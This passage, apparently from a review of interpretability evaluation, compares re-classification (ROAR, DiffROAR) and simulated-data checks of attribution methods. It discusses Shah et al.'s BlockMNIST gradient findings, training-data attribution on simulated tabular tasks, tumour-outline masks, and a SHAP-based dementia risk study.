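*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) found the same kind of disagreement for explanations that score training data instead of input features. It studies models for tabular data that learn from thousands of simulated tasks. The attribution methods score each task by its influence on what the model later does. Because a program generated the tasks, the researchers know the source of each one and can check whether the highest-ranked tasks come from the source linked to a given behaviour. They can also remove the highest-ranked tasks and retrain the model.

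Removing the 5% of tasks ranked highest by the Influence method lowered the model's AUC by 0.013, compared with about 0.002 for a random 5%. Influence also did best when the researchers removed 10%. But for a shortcut the model had learned, another method, TracIn, was better at picking out tasks from the known source, although it did worse on removal. The researchers therefore don't treat the known source as proof of what caused the behaviour, and they test the effect of the tasks separately.

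### An image with one informative half

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, applied both kinds of check to plain gradients, although mostly to different images. For re-classification, they trained one new network on the k% of pixels with the largest gradients and another on the k% with the smallest:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

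A random ranking scores zero on average, and a good heatmap should score well above zero.

Gradients of ordinary networks passed on photographs of house numbers but scored close to zero on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Cai and colleagues got a similar result on CIFAR-10, possibly because they ranked pixels by signed scores. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and ignored the sign, so signed ranking can't explain their result.

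Networks with adversarial training did much better. For three other network designs, keeping 20% of the pixels gave scores of roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with ordinary training and about 15 with adversarial training.

The kept pixels differed from image to image, so mask leakage could have affected these scores. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the hidden pixels with random noise instead of zeros. This doesn't rule out leakage, since a network can probably recognise noise as easily as black pixels.

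They acknowledge that retraining can't settle the matter on photographs, so they built BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains the same square pattern in every image. The order of the blocks is random.

The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions, which is good evidence that they relied on the digit. But the gradients highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks and only the digit in networks with adversarial training. Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion (which covers one patch at a time) showed the same difference.

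Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that the gradients also mark places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the data in which the digit is always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks then marked only the digit. When the digit was moved to the bottom, these networks were right only about 55% of the time, so they had evidently not learned to recognise digits there.

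They also prove that this can happen in a simplified dataset with, for example, ten positions, where the signal appears in one of the first five and the last five contain only noise. A very wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution whose gradient is equally large at all five possible signal positions and zero at the rest. The mass accuracy of that heatmap would be only 0.2 if each image's mask covered just its own signal position, but 1 if a single mask for the whole dataset covered all five.

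Whether the gradients are wrong depends on what the heatmap is for. A gradient measures how sensitive the network's output is to changes in the image, and drawing a digit in the uninformative block might well change that output. But anyone who uses the heatmap to find the evidence in this image would wrongly conclude that the square pattern matters.

Shah and colleagues report DiffROAR for the photographs but not for BlockMNIST, though we can guess what re-classification would show there. If researchers kept the highlighted pixels in both blocks, enough of the digit would probably remain for a new network to distinguish a 0 from a 1. The heatmap would then pass, although much of its importance lies in a block without information, as in the suppressor dataset.

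The two checks do agree that gradients are more informative after adversarial training, as McClure and colleagues also found with maps of brain activity. But this compares networks, so it doesn't show that the checks would agree on the best attribution method for one network. Shah and colleagues also concede that tests like ROAR are of no use when every feature carries the same information, as in the redundant dataset.

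### When the checks use different data

Several studies run one check on simulated data and the other on real data, which makes a disagreement hard to interpret. Katakam did this with the tables described earlier. The ROAR ranking on the income data was nearly the reverse of the mass accuracy ranking on the simulated linear task (a rank correlation of −0.9), but the ROAR ranking on the credit card data largely matched it (0.6). Since the ROAR scores were almost equal, the reversal is weak evidence that the checks themselves conflict.

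In medical images, a doctor's outline of a tumour can serve as the mask, which lets researchers compare overlap and removal on the same real images. Some researchers train a network to produce heatmaps that match such outlines. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, argue that better overlap supports only a claim about where the heatmap points. The network may not rely more on the tumour, since the dataset also contains other clues, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. They measure reliance separately by removing or restoring pixels, but treat these scores as complementary evidence because the results depend on what replaces the removed pixels and on how the image is divided into regions.

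### The dementia study listed under both checks

*Efficient and Explainable Risk Assessments for Imminent Dementia* (2021) is the only study that Martin and colleagues count under both simulated data and re-classification. Beebe-Wang, Okeson and colleagues trained a model made of many decision trees to predict whether older people would develop dementia within three years. They used yearly records of 1,597 people, including memory tests, medical history and genetic risk.

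They averaged the SHAP scores over the training group and kept four short cognitive tests and four demographic features, including age and a genetic risk factor. A new model trained on these features reached an AUC of 0.890 on people outside the training group, compared with 0.898 for the model with all the features. The four tests take less than 20 minutes, while the full set takes 98.

For comparison, Beebe-Wang and colleagues chose four other tests by the size of their weights in a linear model and kept the same demographic features. With these, the same type of model had an AUC of 0.805. This is fairly easy to beat, because large weights are a poor guide to which features are informative by themselves, and three of the four tests measured working memory. With the demographic features and only the MMSE, one of the tests selected using SHAP, the AUC was 0.812. The paper reports no comparison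 with randomly chosen tests.

The study's re-classification check is otherwise careful. The researchers kept each person's records on the same side of the split, selected the features without using the test group, and used the same features for everyone. But they note that many of the cognitive tests measure the same abilities, so the result shows that the selected tests are enough for a good prediction, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on them more than on similar tests.

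The simulated data consist of four invented patients. The first has typical values for every feature, and the model puts this patient's risk of dementia at 0.09. Adding one copy of a risky gene variant raises the risk to 0.14, and a very low score on a memory test raises it to 0.16. Both changes together raise it to 0.30, an increase of 0.21, which is more than the 0.12 total of the separate increases. SHAP attributes the higher risk mainly to the altered features.

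This usefully illustrates an interaction, but it is not the first check, because the model was trained on data from real patients and the researchers had not planted any difference between groups for SHAP to detect. Martin and colleagues list no other study under both headings, so their review contains no dementia study that ran both checks.
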